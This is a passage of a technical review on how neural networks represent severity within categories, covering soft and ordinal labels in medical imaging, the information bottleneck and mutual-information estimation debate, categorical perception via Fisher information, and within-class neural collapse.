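Digits have no severity scale, but they allow a cleaner test of whether soft labels help or whether collecting more votes simply corrects wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people label digit images, with about six people labelling each one. They trained networks on either the full distribution of answers (soft labels) or only the most common answer (majority labels). On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one network's accuracy against the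 original labels was 73.7 per cent with soft labels and 69.8 per cent with majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the improvement in calibration on difficult images more important than the gain in accuracy. They also collected new labels for synthetic images, each a blend of two digits, whose soft labels had come from a model. People's most common answer differed from the original one for about a third of these images.

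Votes can't distinguish between two inputs that all the raters put in the same category. The soft label is then the same as the hard one, so two eyes that everyone calls normal have identical targets. Finer grading avoids this. *Deep Learning Study of Alkaptonuria Spinal Disease Assesses Global and Regional Severity* used targets from a detailed score of the damage to each disc in the spine. An X-ray that scored 20 points out of 30 had the target 20/30, so two patients with moderate disease could have different targets.

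Comparisons between images can also provide information about a continuous scale, since a doctor can often say that an eye has got worse even when its category has not changed. In *Learning Disease State from Noisy Ordinal Disease Progression Labels*, Schmidt, Heidrich and colleagues (2025) used 14,496 pairs of retinal scans from 68 patients. Eye doctors had labelled each pair better, stable or worse. The network gives each scan a number z and applies the logistic function to the difference between the z values in a pair. The target is 1 for "better", 0.5 for "stable" and 0 for "worse". Pairs with large differences in z showed large visible changes. After the researchers set a cut-off using a few labelled scans, z also separated active from inactive disease better than the features of a plain classifier. They checked the scale by eye and on this related task, not against a continuous measurement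 of severity.

*Comparator Loss* (2025) applies the idea to speech disorders. Training requires only a label for which of two recordings ranks higher, so the method can combine clinical scores with the order in which a patient made the recordings. The resulting severity scores correlated with several clinical ratings that were not used in training.

### What a high rank correlation leaves untested

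A rank correlation covers every pair of cases, and most pairs in a varied test set are easy to order. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026), which scores job candidates with a language model, reports accuracy separately for different pairs of grades. The model put candidates graded 5 above those graded 1 in about 88 per cent of pairs, but it ordered neighbouring grades correctly in only 61 to 64 per cent.

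The effect can be calculated for a score with no order inside its categories. Suppose that a label is always correct and that category i contains a share pᵢ of the cases. Its rank correlation with the true order is

√(1 - (p₁³ + p₂³ + …)).

For three equally common categories, a perfect label would have a rank correlation of √(8/9), or about 0.94. The best score in the retinopathy test was also 0.94, while the plain multi-class score reached only 0.84, less than a perfect three-way label would have in a balanced test set. With the shares of the four breast-density categories in the 2023 preprint by Hoebel and colleagues, a perfect label would have a rank correlation of about 0.93, equal to the best score in the breast-density test.

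The networks may still have learned some order within the categories. Their labels were not perfect, and the correlation of 0.94 probably reflects some of that order, since dropout also brought the scores closer to the 1-to-9 ratings. But the overall correlation cannot separate order within categories from differences between them. A direct test would correlate the scores for only the pre-plus eyes with the experts' ranking of those eyes.

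*Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* did something similar with a different kind of score, the predicted risk that a patient would need a joint replacement on the other side within five years. Among knees of grades 3 and 4, the observed rate of surgery was 11 per cent in the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 53 per cent in the third with the highest. The X-rays contained useful information that the grades left out. But a model had assigned the grades, and the network was trained to predict surgery rather than grades, so the result does not show that training on categories is enough to recover that information.

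Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether a score is evenly spaced. Suppose an ordinal network has q₁ = s(g + 4) and q₂ = s(g - 4), and g measures severity perfectly. When g rises from 0 to 1, in the middle of the pre-plus range, the score rises by 0.04. When g rises from 4 to 5, just past the boundary with plus, the score rises by 0.23. The ranking is perfect, but a doctor using the score to monitor a baby would see almost no change in the first case and a clear change in the second, even though the baby had deteriorated equally in both.

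Treating the steps between categories as equal is an assumption. *Automatic framework for evaluating osteoarthritic cartilage severity* trained a network to predict the knee grade from maps of cartilage thickness and rescaled its output to run from 0 to 100. This treats the step from grade 0 to grade 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the grades specify only an order. *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images* (2026) let a network that generates retinal photographs learn the distances between stages of diabetic retinopathy. The early transitions were subtler than the later ones. These distances describe how different the photographs look, which may not match the harm to the patient.

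Comparisons do not automatically solve the problem, because each one shows which image is worse but not by how much. *DOSE* (2026) tries to estimate the size of these differences by combining many comparisons into one overall score per image, and uses pairs that doctors judged equally severe to decide where one grade ends and the next begins. For breast density, the spacing can be checked against a physical measurement. Hoebel and colleagues report that the multi-class score with dropout had a linear correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the measured density. The retinal and knee scores can be checked only against expert judgement.

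## Why the information in a hidden layer is hard to measure

Between the pixels and the score, the plain classifier in the retinopathy study lost differences in severity that the experts could see, or made them very small. A natural way to find where this happened is to measure how many bits each hidden layer carries about the input and look for a drop. Researchers have published such measurements since 2017, but they soon disagreed about whether the drops came from the network or from the measurement method.

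### The information bottleneck claim

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed describing each layer by two amounts of mutual information. If X is the whole input, Y is the class and T is the layer's representation, then I(X;T) is the number of bits the layer carries about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number it carries about the class. Plotting one against the other gives each layer a point on a chart called the information plane, and the point moves as the network trains.

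The proposal builds on an older idea, the information bottleneck. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, summarise it this way: the best representation is as informative as possible about the class while sharing as little information as possible with the input. In symbols, it minimises

I(X;T) - β I(T;Y),

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the class is worth. In the earlier example with two dice, a throw contains 3.58 bits, and the best representation for telling high from low keeps only 1 of them. By this standard, a network that loses position information inside a category is learning well.

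In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that networks do this. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, which carried about 0.99 bits of information about a two-way class. The hidden layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh, an S-shaped function like the logistic curve that runs from -1 to 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into for every pattern, and calculated both amounts of information from the binned values. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights.

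Class information rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and the estimate of I(X;T) fell over the thousands that followed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression, and attributed compression to randomness in training. The training program calculates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Once the network makes few errors, the random differences between these changes are larger than their average, so the weights drift among settings that fit the labels about equally well. They argued that this drift removes details of the input that are not needed to predict the labels. They believed that this loss of detail largely explains why deep networks classify new inputs correctly instead of memorising the old ones. When they used only 5 per cent of the patterns for training, compression removed class information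 too.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and got the same curves. They then replaced tanh with the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, and the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. When they removed the randomness from training by calculating each change to the weights from the full training set, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Networks that compressed also did not reliably do better on new inputs. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the patterns compressed while overfitting, and networks without a nonlinear function did not compress, whether they did well or badly on new data.

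The argument continued in public during peer review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of estimating mutual information incorrectly and produced a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimation methods and still found no compression in ReLU networks.

In another experiment, more relevant to a continuous scale, they gave a linear network 100 input numbers, of which only 30 affected the target. Information about the 70 irrelevant numbers grew at first and then fell, while total information about the input kept rising. I(X;T) is also a total, so a doctor could not use even a correct measurement of it to determine whether a layer had lost information about severity.

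### Infinite, or the same for all weights

Both sides used estimates because the exact value of I(X;T) is uninformative in the networks they studied. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is so for networks that add no noise and use a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh.

Take first an input that varies continuously, such as the x of the one-number classifier, and a single unit with the activation

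h = tanh(k(x-0.5)).

The unit's weight, k, sets how steep the curve is. For any positive k, this function is strictly increasing, so it loses none of the infinitely many bits in x. The mutual information is therefore infinite whether k is 1 or 100. It is also infinite for a whole layer, whose activations also vary continuously with the input.

The other case is a finite data set of N different inputs, all equally likely. Each input then gets its own vector of activations, except at special weight settings that random initialization has zero probability of producing. The exact vector therefore identifies the input, so I(X;T) is log₂ N bits. For the 4,096 patterns, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. This holds even for a layer of two units, because two numbers with unlimited digits can distinguish 4,096 patterns. The information about the class also stays constant, at the 0.99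 bits that the patterns themselves carry.

ReLU is not strictly increasing, so two inputs that differ only in units it sets to zero produce the same output. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, still expects most networks to keep all the inputs in a data set distinct, because a data set is tiny compared with the space of possible inputs and most activation functions are strictly increasing over part of their range.

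The curves from 2017 therefore cannot show a fall in I(X;T), since in those networks it could not change.

### What the bins respond to

Binning makes the estimate of I(X;T) finite and lets it vary with the weights. For given weights, each input always falls in the same bin, so the estimate equals the entropy of the bins. It is high when the inputs spread evenly over many bins and low when most of them share a few.

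We can estimate the information in the single tanh unit using bins of width 0.1, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the activations run from -0.46 to 0.46. The inputs spread fairly evenly over ten bins, and the estimate is 3.3 bits. At k = 100 the curve is so steep that 97 per cent of the inputs land in the two end bins, and the estimate is 1.3 bits. The estimate falls by two bits even though the function is one-to-one at both values of k, so x can be recovered exactly from either activation.

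| Weight k | Bits with bins of width 0.1 | Bits with bins of width 0.001 | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.6 | infinite |
| 1 | 3.3 | 9.8 | infinite |
| 3 | 4.1 | 10.6 | infinite |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.9 | infinite |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | infinite |

As k grows, the estimate first rises and then falls. Training usually starts with small weights and increases them, so a tanh unit can produce an apparent compression phase just by becoming steeper. Saxe and colleagues published a similar calculation for a normally distributed input and 30 bins. Their estimate rose with the weight and then fell towards 1 bit, the information needed to choose between the two end bins. With ReLU, the estimate kept rising, because positive activations have no upper limit and a larger weight spreads them over more bins.

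All the information that appears to be lost in the table is about position. In the sharp example, where an input is "high" exactly when x exceeds 0.5, the sign of h gives the class. One bin edge lies at zero, so every binned reading in the table carries the full 1 bit of class information. The sharp classifier's score, s(100(x-0.5)), is the tanh curve with k = 50, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Binned estimates can also differ between classifiers that behave identically. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and one network has a hidden unit that outputs x, which the next layer multiplies by 1. An otherwise identical network has a unit that outputs 10x, which the next layer multiplies by 0.1. Both networks give the same answer to every input, but with bins of width 0.1, the estimate is 3.3 bits for the first unit and 6.6 bits for the second.

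The estimates can violate the data processing inequality by assigning a layer more information about the input than the layer before it. Geiger cites a network studied by Schiemer and Ye in which a layer of 12 units had a higher estimate than the layer of 2 units that fed it. The estimate was higher because the wider layer had more possible combinations of bins. Lorenzen and colleagues found a violation for information about the class when they divided a ReLU network's activations into 30 bins.

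### Conflicting results

Geiger's review covers 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The experiments differ in their networks, their data, and how they estimate information. Geiger argues that charts made with different estimators show different things even when their axes have the same labels.

He distinguishes two geometric changes that lower most estimates. The whole set of representations can shrink, or the representations can gather into tight clusters. Estimates that use a fixed bin width fall in both cases. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell instead adjusted the bins to the activations at every epoch, so a simple change of scale does not affect their estimate. Depending on the random starting weights, their estimate rose and then fell, fell and then rose, only rose, or did not change.

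Estimators that use a second neural network have given conflicting results about compression. Jónsson and colleagues found compression in the deep layers from the first epoch. Darlow and Storkey found it at the end of training and mostly in the early layers. Elad and colleagues found none unless they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the activations.

Class information is finite, so it should be easier to estimate, but a poor choice of resolution can also distort the estimate. Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi studied a network that recognised handwritten digits with 97 per cent accuracy, and estimated that its last layer carried about 1 bit of information about the digit. If the ten digits are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits. Geiger suspects that the estimator was badly tuned or had too little data.

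On whether compression helps a network classify new inputs, Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. Wide and convolutional layers often keep almost every input in a data set distinct, and networks with such layers still perform very well. (Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in an image.)

### Adding noise to the network

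One way to get a meaningful value is to change the network so that it loses information. Goldfeld and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training. If the representations of two inputs are much closer together than the noise level, the inputs become hard to distinguish, both for the next layer and for an observer. I(X;T) is then finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

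Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors on 10,000 test images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and 2,200 at 0.5.

The simplest example has one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, with -3, -1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same activation and the unit carries no information about them. As the weight grows, the activations separate, and at a low noise level the information approaches 2 bits. The tanh curve then flattens for the three inputs in the first class, and their activations merge one after another. If each merger were complete, the information would fall to 1.5 bits and then to 0.81, the entropy of the class, because the unit would still distinguish the two classes but no longer the inputs within the first.

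With more noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. So the same movement of the activations counts as compression at one noise level but not at another.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy version of the 2017 network. In the fifth layer, the information rose while the representations spread out, then began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to cluster. Limiting how much the weights could grow prevented the clustering and removed nearly all the compression. Accuracy on new inputs was 98 per cent with this limit and 97 per cent without it, which is further evidence against the idea that compression makes networks generalise. When they doubled the noise from 0.005 to 0.01, the representations still clustered but the information hardly fell.

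The number of samples this method needs to estimate the information grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For one layer of the small network, guaranteeing an error below about 10 per cent of the chart's height would in theory take 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result.

They also applied the cruder binned measure to a convolutional network for digits. Even with only two bins per unit, nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own combination of bins, so the estimate for the whole layer stayed at its maximum throughout training. Yet measuring distances showed that, in the last two layers, images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits.

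### Rounding inside the network

Lorenzen and colleagues used rounding instead of noise. During training, their networks rounded every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. The calculation looks like binning, but any loss the rounding causes is real, because the rounding is part of the network and later layers have no access to the digits it removes.

On the 4,096 patterns, the output layer compressed in both tanh and ReLU networks. The last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, but the information in its other hidden layers stayed almost constant near the maximum, and no ReLU hidden layer showed a compression phase. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original finding was not just an artefact of binning. That is fair for the last hidden layer of the tanh network, but the compression that the 30-bin estimates had shown in the other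 hidden layers did not reappear.

With 32-bit activations, the networks lost almost no information between layers. With 4-bit activations, more layers lost information and the charts looked more like the binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. The coarse bins had therefore hidden differences that the networks were using.

For handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues got useful measurements of information only when the network had a layer of two units, which limited accuracy to about 90 per cent. Wider networks exceeded 95 per cent, but the measured information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last.

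### Binary networks and the log₂ N limit

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied an extreme form of rounding, in which hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of D such units has 2^D possible patterns. The true value of I(X;T) equals the entropy of these patterns, so it is finite and at most D bits.

To estimate this entropy, the researchers run N test inputs through the network and count how often each pattern occurs. If every input produces a different pattern, each pattern has an observed frequency of 1/N and the estimate is log₂ N bits. The estimate can't exceed this limit, however much information the layer carries, so it is at most about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs and 13.3 bits for 10,000.

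Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem with simulated coin tosses. Twenty fair coins have an entropy of 20 bits, but the estimate from 1,000 throws of all twenty was only about 10 bits. The estimates were already too low with seven or eight coins, well before they levelled off near 10 bits. From this and earlier theory, they conclude that about 800 test inputs are enough for a layer of 7 binary units, and 10,000 for a layer of 10.

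They therefore call the 8-bit estimates of Lorenzen and colleagues unreliable. A layer of eight units with 256 levels each has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, far too many to sample. This objection holds for the digit images, which are a sample from a much larger population. It doesn't apply to the artificial task, whose 4,096 inputs are the whole population, so the entropy over them is exact. In both cases, a value near log₂ N means only that almost every one of the N inputs tested had its own pattern.

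Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on four data sets and mostly measured layers of ten units or fewer. In most cases, information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak. One network classified handwritten digits with 96.8 per cent accuracy. Its information about the input ended slightly above 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally common classes, so the layer had come close to using one pattern per digit.

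Low information did not consistently go with high accuracy. Across groups of networks with different amounts of weight decay, the rank correlation between information and accuracy ranged from -0.76 to 0.86. A negative value means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that one reason for the mixed results is that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to pick up what the task requires.

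### Stating the resolution

Geiger agrees with Goldfeld and colleagues that binned and noisy estimates are still useful for describing geometry. At a given bin width or noise level, the estimates indicate how much a layer's representations cluster or shrink. Goldfeld and colleagues propose studying the clustering directly. Within-class collapse, the shrinking of differences inside a class, can be measured from distances without estimating information in bits.

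A figure for the information lost in a layer means little without the precision at which the layer is read. The steep tanh unit loses nothing in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so with k = 100 the activation rounds to exactly 1 for every x above about 0.59 and to exactly -1 for every x below about 0.41. This gives 82 per cent of the inputs one of two values, and no later layer can recover their order from this unit. At k = 1, the same arithmetic keeps the whole range in order at a very fine resolution.

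The amount of information a unit carries also depends on where the noise enters. If a camera adds random error to x before the unit receives it, the unit's information about the true x is finite. In exact arithmetic, that information is the same at k = 1 and k = 100, because the unit passes on the noisy reading without further loss. If the error enters after the unit, a steep curve loses much more information than a shallow one, because most values of x then produce outputs that differ by less than the noise. In a network that reads photographs of eyes, camera noise limits how much information about severity any layer can carry, and noise or rounding inside the network determines how much of that information a particular layer loses.

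## How hidden layers compress differences inside a category

In the retinopathy study, the plain classifier gave nearly the same score to eyes that experts had rated 1, 2 or 3. People do something similar with speech sounds. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trace this finding to a 1957 experiment by Liberman and colleagues, who played American listeners synthetic syllables that changed in even steps from "ba" to "da". The listeners could distinguish a "ba" from a "da" more easily than two different "ba" sounds, even when the physical difference was the same.

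Two values of x that differ by a given amount are easier to tell apart when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they belong to the same category. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Later experiments found it for colours between blue and green, for musical intervals and for faces morphed between two familiar people. It also appears in the hidden layers of neural networks.

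### Fisher information

Total mutual information can't show this effect, because it is one number for the whole range of x (and infinite for a noiseless unit). Fisher information has a separate value at each x, which measures how well an observer can use a noisy representation to distinguish nearby values of x.

Suppose a unit outputs f(x) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Its Fisher information is

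F(x) = (f'(x)/σ)²,

where f'(x) is the slope of the curve. A small step δ in x moves the average output by f'(x)δ, which is δ√F(x) standard deviations of the noise. Psychologists call this number d′ and use it to measure how well people tell two stimuli apart.

Take the unit f(x) = tanh(10(x-0.5)) with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

| x | Slope | Fisher information | Shift in output for a step of 0.01, in standard deviations |
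|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 7,100 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

An observer can usually detect the step at the boundary from one reading, but has almost no chance of detecting the same step at 0.9. Raising the input from 0.75 to 1 changes the output by only 0.013, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

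Fisher information also limits how precisely an observer can estimate x. Under the Cramér-Rao bound, an estimate that is right on average has a standard deviation of at least 1/√F(x). This minimum is 0.005 at the boundary and 3.7 at x = 0.9. The second value is nearly four times the full range of x, so an observer can tell little more from the reading than that x is high.

When several units have independent noise, their Fisher information adds. A hundred copies of this unit would make d′ ten times as large, which still gives only 0.03 at x = 0.9. Units that are steep in different places would help much more.

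### Why training favours the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain categorical perception as a consequence of minimising cross-entropy loss. Let X be the input, Y the class and T the last hidden layer. Averaged over the whole population of inputs, the loss is the sum of three terms:

average loss = H(Y|X) + [I(X;Y) - I(T;Y)] + decoding error.

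The first term is the uncertainty about the class that remains even when the whole input is known. It is 0.46 bits in the gradual example, and no network can reduce it. The second term is the class information that the hidden layers lose. The decoding error is the gap between the network's output probabilities and the best possible probabilities given T. The hidden layers can therefore lower the loss only by preserving class information, however the output layer uses it.

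How much class information they lose at a given x depends on how quickly Q changes there. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call this rate the categorical Fisher information. For two classes it is

F_cat(x) = (dQ/dx)²/(Q(1-Q)).

In the gradual example, this comes to 100Q(1-Q), which is 25 at the boundary and 1.8 at x = 0.9. For a layer with many units and little noise, they show that the lost class information is approximately

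½ × the average of F_cat(x)/F(x) over all inputs.

The result is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The loss is greatest where the class probability changes quickly but the representation changes slowly. If a layer's total sensitivity is limited, it should therefore be more sensitive near the boundary than inside the categories.

We can calculate the benefit for a unit whose output must stay between -1 and 1, again with noise of 0.05. If the output is a straight line in x, the unit loses about 0.0045 of the 0.54 bits that x carries about the class. If its Fisher information is proportional to F_cat instead, it loses about 0.0036 bits, which is only about a thousandth of a bit less. Both losses grow with the square of the noise, so the shape of the output curve matters more in a noisier layer.

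The second curve is also fairly gentle. A step at the boundary is just under four times as easy to detect as the same step at 0.9, compared with about 750 times for the tanh unit in the table. Where categories overlap, then, the theory supports a moderate stretch near the boundary and gives no reason to flatten the rest. The sharp example is different, because Q is constant inside each category and F_cat is zero there. Nothing in the loss rewards the network for preserving those differences. (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume overlapping categories, so the sharp example is a limiting case of their theory.)

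They also found that F_cat peaks exactly at the boundary when both categories are normal distributions with the same spread, but otherwise the peak moves towards the wider category. For categories centred at -1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at -0.09 and the peak is at about 0. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at 0.81, well inside the wider category.

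Real inputs vary in many directions, so Fisher information becomes a matrix that gives a value for each direction. With two classes, F_cat is zero in every direction perpendicular to the one in which the class probability changes fastest. With C classes, at most C - 1 independent directions affect the class probabilities at any point. A network that grades eyes into three categories therefore needs to stay sensitive to at most two independent directions of change around each photograph.

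Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare their account with the information bottleneck, which minimises I(X;T) - β I(T;Y). Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to the limit of infinite β, where discarding information about the input does not improve the objective. In their account, differences inside a category shrink because sensitivity is limited and more of it is needed near the category boundary.

### Continua between two images

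Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested networks for categorical perception with images that change gradually from one category to another. They made these images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. Moving in small steps from the list for a 4 to the list for a 9 produces a series of plausible digits in between. Mixing the two images pixel by pixel would only show both digits on top of each other.

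The 2021 experiments used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units and measured the distance between its representations of neighbouring images in such a series. Before training, the distances were roughly equal along the series. After training, they peaked clearly where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. Even steps in the autoencoder's list need not be even steps in the image, so the images themselves could have caused the peak. But the same images produced no peak before training, so it came from learning the categories.

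The effect grew with depth. In a network with three hidden layers, the results averaged over many series between different digits showed a peak at the boundary in every layer, with the strongest in the deepest layer.

In a larger convolutional network, trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the layers varied more in their behaviour. The test images changed from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. In the first convolutional layers, the distance between neighbouring images did not peak at the boundary between cats and dogs. It was largest where the image visibly changed, such as when a tongue appeared. In the last convolutional layers, representations of images within a category still differed, but the distance peaked clearly at the boundary. In the last hidden layer, only neighbouring images on opposite sides of the boundary were far apart.

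Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also compared distances between images of the same category with distances between images of different categories. This comparison does not require a continuous series. In a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first convolutional layers separated the categories little better than an untrained network did. The last two layers before the output separated them best.

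These studies used the angle between two representations as a substitute for Fisher information, which is hard to calculate in a deep network. In 2025, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked the substitute by adding noise to the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, which let them calculate the Fisher information exactly. Along a series of 31 images from a 4 to a 9, both measures peaked near the boundary and had almost the same shape. Along another series, from a 1 to a 7, the responses of many individual units changed smoothly and tended to change fastest in the transition between the two digits.

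The 2021 paper also examines how noise affects different directions in a small network with two-dimensional inputs and two overlapping classes. The researchers calculated which noiseless input would have produced each noisy pattern of activations. After training, these reconstructed inputs stayed close to the true input in the direction across the class boundary but scattered more widely along it. The network had become least sensitive to changes that could not affect the class.

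### Jumps that come from the input format

Some jumps in hidden layers don't come from learning to classify. In the single-author preprint *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) studied how six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters represent numbers. He inserted the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the distance between the hidden representations of every pair of numbers.

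He then compared two ways of predicting the order of these distances. The first uses the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, so 4 and 8 are as far apart as 8 and 16. The second adds a fixed amount to that difference when one number is below 10 and the other is not. The second method predicted the order better in every middle layer he had chosen for the main test, in all six models. On average, it raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model. For numbers from 70 to 130, with the fixed amount added at 100 instead, the gain was 0.16 to 0.48.

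The larger gain for the numbers from 70 to 130 does not necessarily mean a larger jump in the representation, because the correlations there had much more room to improve. These numbers cover a narrow range on a logarithmic scale, and without the jump their best correlations were only 0.14 to 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 around 10.

Adding the jump made the predictions worse at 15, where the number of digits does not change, and helped only slightly at 150. It also made them worse for temperatures on either side of the boundary between "cold" and "hot", which Cacioli placed at about 22°C. He concludes that a change in a number's written format is enough to produce the jump. Most of the models also split two-digit numbers into more tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) than single digits. But the two Llama models encode 9 and 10 as one token each and still had a jump,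 so the token count cannot be the whole explanation.

The cause here differs from the one in the digit and cat-and-dog experiments. Nobody had trained the language models to sort numbers into one-digit and two-digit groups, and only two of the six could reliably do so when asked. Nor had anyone trained them to classify temperatures as hot or cold, so the negative result for temperature does not contradict the theory that category training stretches the boundary. Someone studying a classifier should check whether a jump was already present in the input or in the untrained network.

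### Measuring within-class collapse

The continua show compression along chosen paths between two images. Researchers can also measure within-class collapse by calculating how tightly the representations of all inputs in a category cluster.

The usual measure, which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define for the layer just before the output, is

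Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C.

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their average, and C is the number of classes. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division for matrices but ignores directions in which Σ_B is zero. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries. The value is zero when collapse is complete.

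With a single unit, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose that early in training two "low" inputs give activations of -0.6 and 0.2, and two "high" inputs give -0.2 and 0.6. The class means are -0.2 and 0.2, so Σ_B is 0.04. Each activation lies 0.4 from its class mean, so Σ_W is 0.16. The measure is (0.16/0.04)/2 = 2. Later in training, the "low" inputs give -1.1 and -0.9, and the "high" inputs give 0.9 and 1.1. Now Σ_B is 1, Σ_W is 0.01, and the measure is 0.005.

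Multiplying every activation by ten would change the binned estimates of mutual information but not this measure. However, the measure doesn't show whether inputs inside a class keep their order. The table gives the measure for the unit tanh(k(x-0.5)), using the two classes from the sharp example, and compares it with the effect of a step of 0.01 when the noise is 0.05.

| Weight k | Collapse measure | Shift at x = 0.5, in standard deviations | Shift at x = 0.9, in standard deviations |
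|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 18.5 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The measure falls by a third between k = 1 and k = 3, but steps near x = 0.9 become slightly easier to detect. At k = 10 and k = 100, the noise hides the detail inside the category. With exact arithmetic and no noise, an observer could recover x at every value of k.

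The collapse measure can even be zero when a representation contains the exact value of x. Suppose one unit outputs -1 for "low" and 1 for "high", and a second outputs the position within the category, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The second unit has the same average in both classes, so Σ_B is zero in its direction and the pseudo-inverse excludes its variation from the measure. The first unit doesn't vary within either class, so the measure is zero, although the two units together determine x exactly.

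### How often collapse happens

Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that if a classifier is trained for long enough, its representations of training inputs from the same class move closer together. They also found that the class means and the weights of the final layer settle into a regular arrangement, and they called the whole pattern neural collapse.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that even the 2020 results depended on how difficult the task was. The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits and above 1 for the hardest task, a subset of ImageNet with 600 training images per class.

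Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simpler measure, the typical distance of a representation from its class mean divided by the length of that mean. They obtained an average of 0.00075 on handwritten digits, and for ImageNet they cite a value of 0.33 from a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues. They offer two further reasons why ordinary training stops short of full collapse. Programmers usually stop training when accuracy on separate validation images no longer improves, and they often alter the training images at random, which adds variation within each class. The 2020 experiments used much longer training and no such alterations.

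Hill and colleagues had expected collapse to explain why retraining only the last layer of a network can improve its accuracy on rare kinds of input. They took networks pretrained on large general datasets and trained them further on two image datasets and two text datasets. Because the representations had around 100,000 numbers or more, they estimated the collapse measure by random sampling. The measure fell in the first few epochs, then stayed fairly constant, and it did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training data and on new data were within a factor of ten of each other.

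How a medical classifier handles new data matters more than how it handles its training data. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work that describes collapse as happening only on the training set. If so, a network could represent all its pre-plus training photographs almost identically and still spread out its representations of new patients' photographs.

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that its image classifiers were also far from collapse, with a measure above 1. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean was much less accurate than using the networks, whereas in a collapsed network the two methods would agree. Yet the representations had a simple structure. In wide, deep networks, a classifier that saw only whether each activation in the last hidden layer was positive or negative was about as accurate as the full network. When the researchers replaced the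 size of every activation with a random number but kept its sign, one type of network still classified 93 to 95 per cent of images correctly.

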